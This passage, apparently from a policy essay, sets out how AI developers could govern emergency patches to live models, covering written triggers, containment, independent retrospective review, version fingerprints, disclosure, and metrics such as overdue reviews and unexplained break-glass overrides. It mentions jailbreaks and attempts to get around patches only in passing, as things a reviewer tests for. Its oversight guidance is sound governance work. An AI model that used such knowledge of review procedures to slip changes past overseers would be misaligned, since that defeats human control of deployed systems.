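| Written triggers | The IRS ties emergency changes to serious incidents and service failures | Use the severity of a jailbreak or harmful behaviour |
| Containment first | NIST calls for rollback procedures, and Cloudflare falls back on the last good configuration | Rule out containment before releasing new behaviour |
| Narrowest layer first | No close equivalent | The order of the layers and the conditions for weights |
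| Second approver | Google requires one for most code | Keep the requirement in emergencies, except for break-glass access |
| Minimum test set | NIST expects tests even for changes approved in advance | What the set contains |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike and Cloudflare now use it for configuration | Set the length of each stage by the harm it costs and prevents |
| Automatic expiry | Some emergency laws expire, but Google's overrides only trigger repeated warnings | Revert to containment on a fixed date |
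| No bundling | DORA's research favours small releases | Ban unrelated changes altogether during an emergency |

### What the retrospective review should require

NIST's guide supports the basic idea of testing and approving an emergency change after it is made, and the IRS won't close an emergency record until the required reviews are complete. The more detailed requirements below are mostly inferences.

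1. **A deadline.** The clock starts when the change goes live. In the invented example it should run for no more than 14 days, and the patch expires if the review is unfinished.
2. **An independent reviewer.** This person did not write or approve the change and doesn't report to anyone who did. For the most severe cases the reviewer should come from outside the company. OpenAI's own staff reviewed the GPT-4o episode, and reporters later found important things that the published account had left out.
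3. **Proof of which version ran.** The developer keeps a fingerprint of the weights (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does). It also saves the full text the model received, the classifier and its threshold, and the times when each was live. A saved copy of the prompt file is not enough, because in July 2025 Grok received instructions that were not in its published prompt.
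4. **The difference from the last fully reviewed version.** Comparing a patch only with the one before it would hide the effect of ten small patches in a row. For prompts and code, the reviewer can read the changed lines. For weights, the reviewer has to examine the training examples and compare the two models' behaviour.
5. **A full re-evaluation.** It covers the exact version that is live, and includes people who know about the patch and try to get around it.
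6. **A judgement on the emergency.** The reviewer asks what staff knew when they declared it, whether it met a written trigger, and whether containment would have been enough. A patch that worked may still have been an abuse of the procedure.
7. **A decision.** The developer keeps the change, replaces it or reverts it, and records who decided. If the patch itself failed, the developer should also find the cause and draw up a plan to deal with it, which NIST added to its catalogue in 2025.
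8. **Disclosure.** The developer publishes what went wrong, what it changed and when, which tests it postponed, and what they later showed. It can hold back details that would help an attacker until the fix has passed its tests.

The main objection is that a company patching its model every few days can't run a separate two-week evaluation for each patch. One re-evaluation could cover several patches if the version under test includes them all and none has passed its own deadline. The reviewer would still have to judge each emergency separately, but that takes only hours.

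A developer could also stop new patches from using the emergency route while any review is overdue. Staff could still respond to an emergency by rolling back, redirecting or withdrawing the model. They would lose only the ability to add more untested behaviour to a system that already contains some.

### Figures to track

Managers need a few numbers to see whether the procedure is working.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What it may reveal |
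|---|---|---|
| Emergency share | Emergency changes divided by all changes to the live service | A rise suggests misuse, or a normal process that is too slow |
| Overdue reviews | Number past the deadline, and the age of the oldest | Promises that nobody is keeping |
| Unjustified emergencies | Share of completed reviews that found no real emergency | A long run of zeros may mean that reviewers aren't asking |
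| Serious regressions | Share of completed reviews that found one | How risky the developer's quick patches are |
| Renewals | Emergency changes extended past their first end date | Temporary fixes becoming permanent |
| Unexplained overrides | Break-glass uses with no linked incident | Habit, or an insider |

The share of changes labeled as emergencies is the easiest of these measures to manipulate, because staff can relabel emergency changes as standard ones. CrowdStrike's faulty file wouldn't have counted as an emergency change. A developer should therefore list the standard changes that reached every user at once, too.

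Unfinished remedies need tracking too. After an outage on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare promised to stop single updates from spreading across its whole network. When the December outage came less than three weeks later, Cloudflare said those measures would have helped but weren't finished.

The share of serious regressions can replace the invented 5% in the trade-off, but estimating it well takes many reviews. After 40 reviews with no serious regression, the chance of one could still be up to 7.5% per patch under the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, the patch in the example would lose its advantage after 11 days, three days before the full re-evaluation was due to finish.
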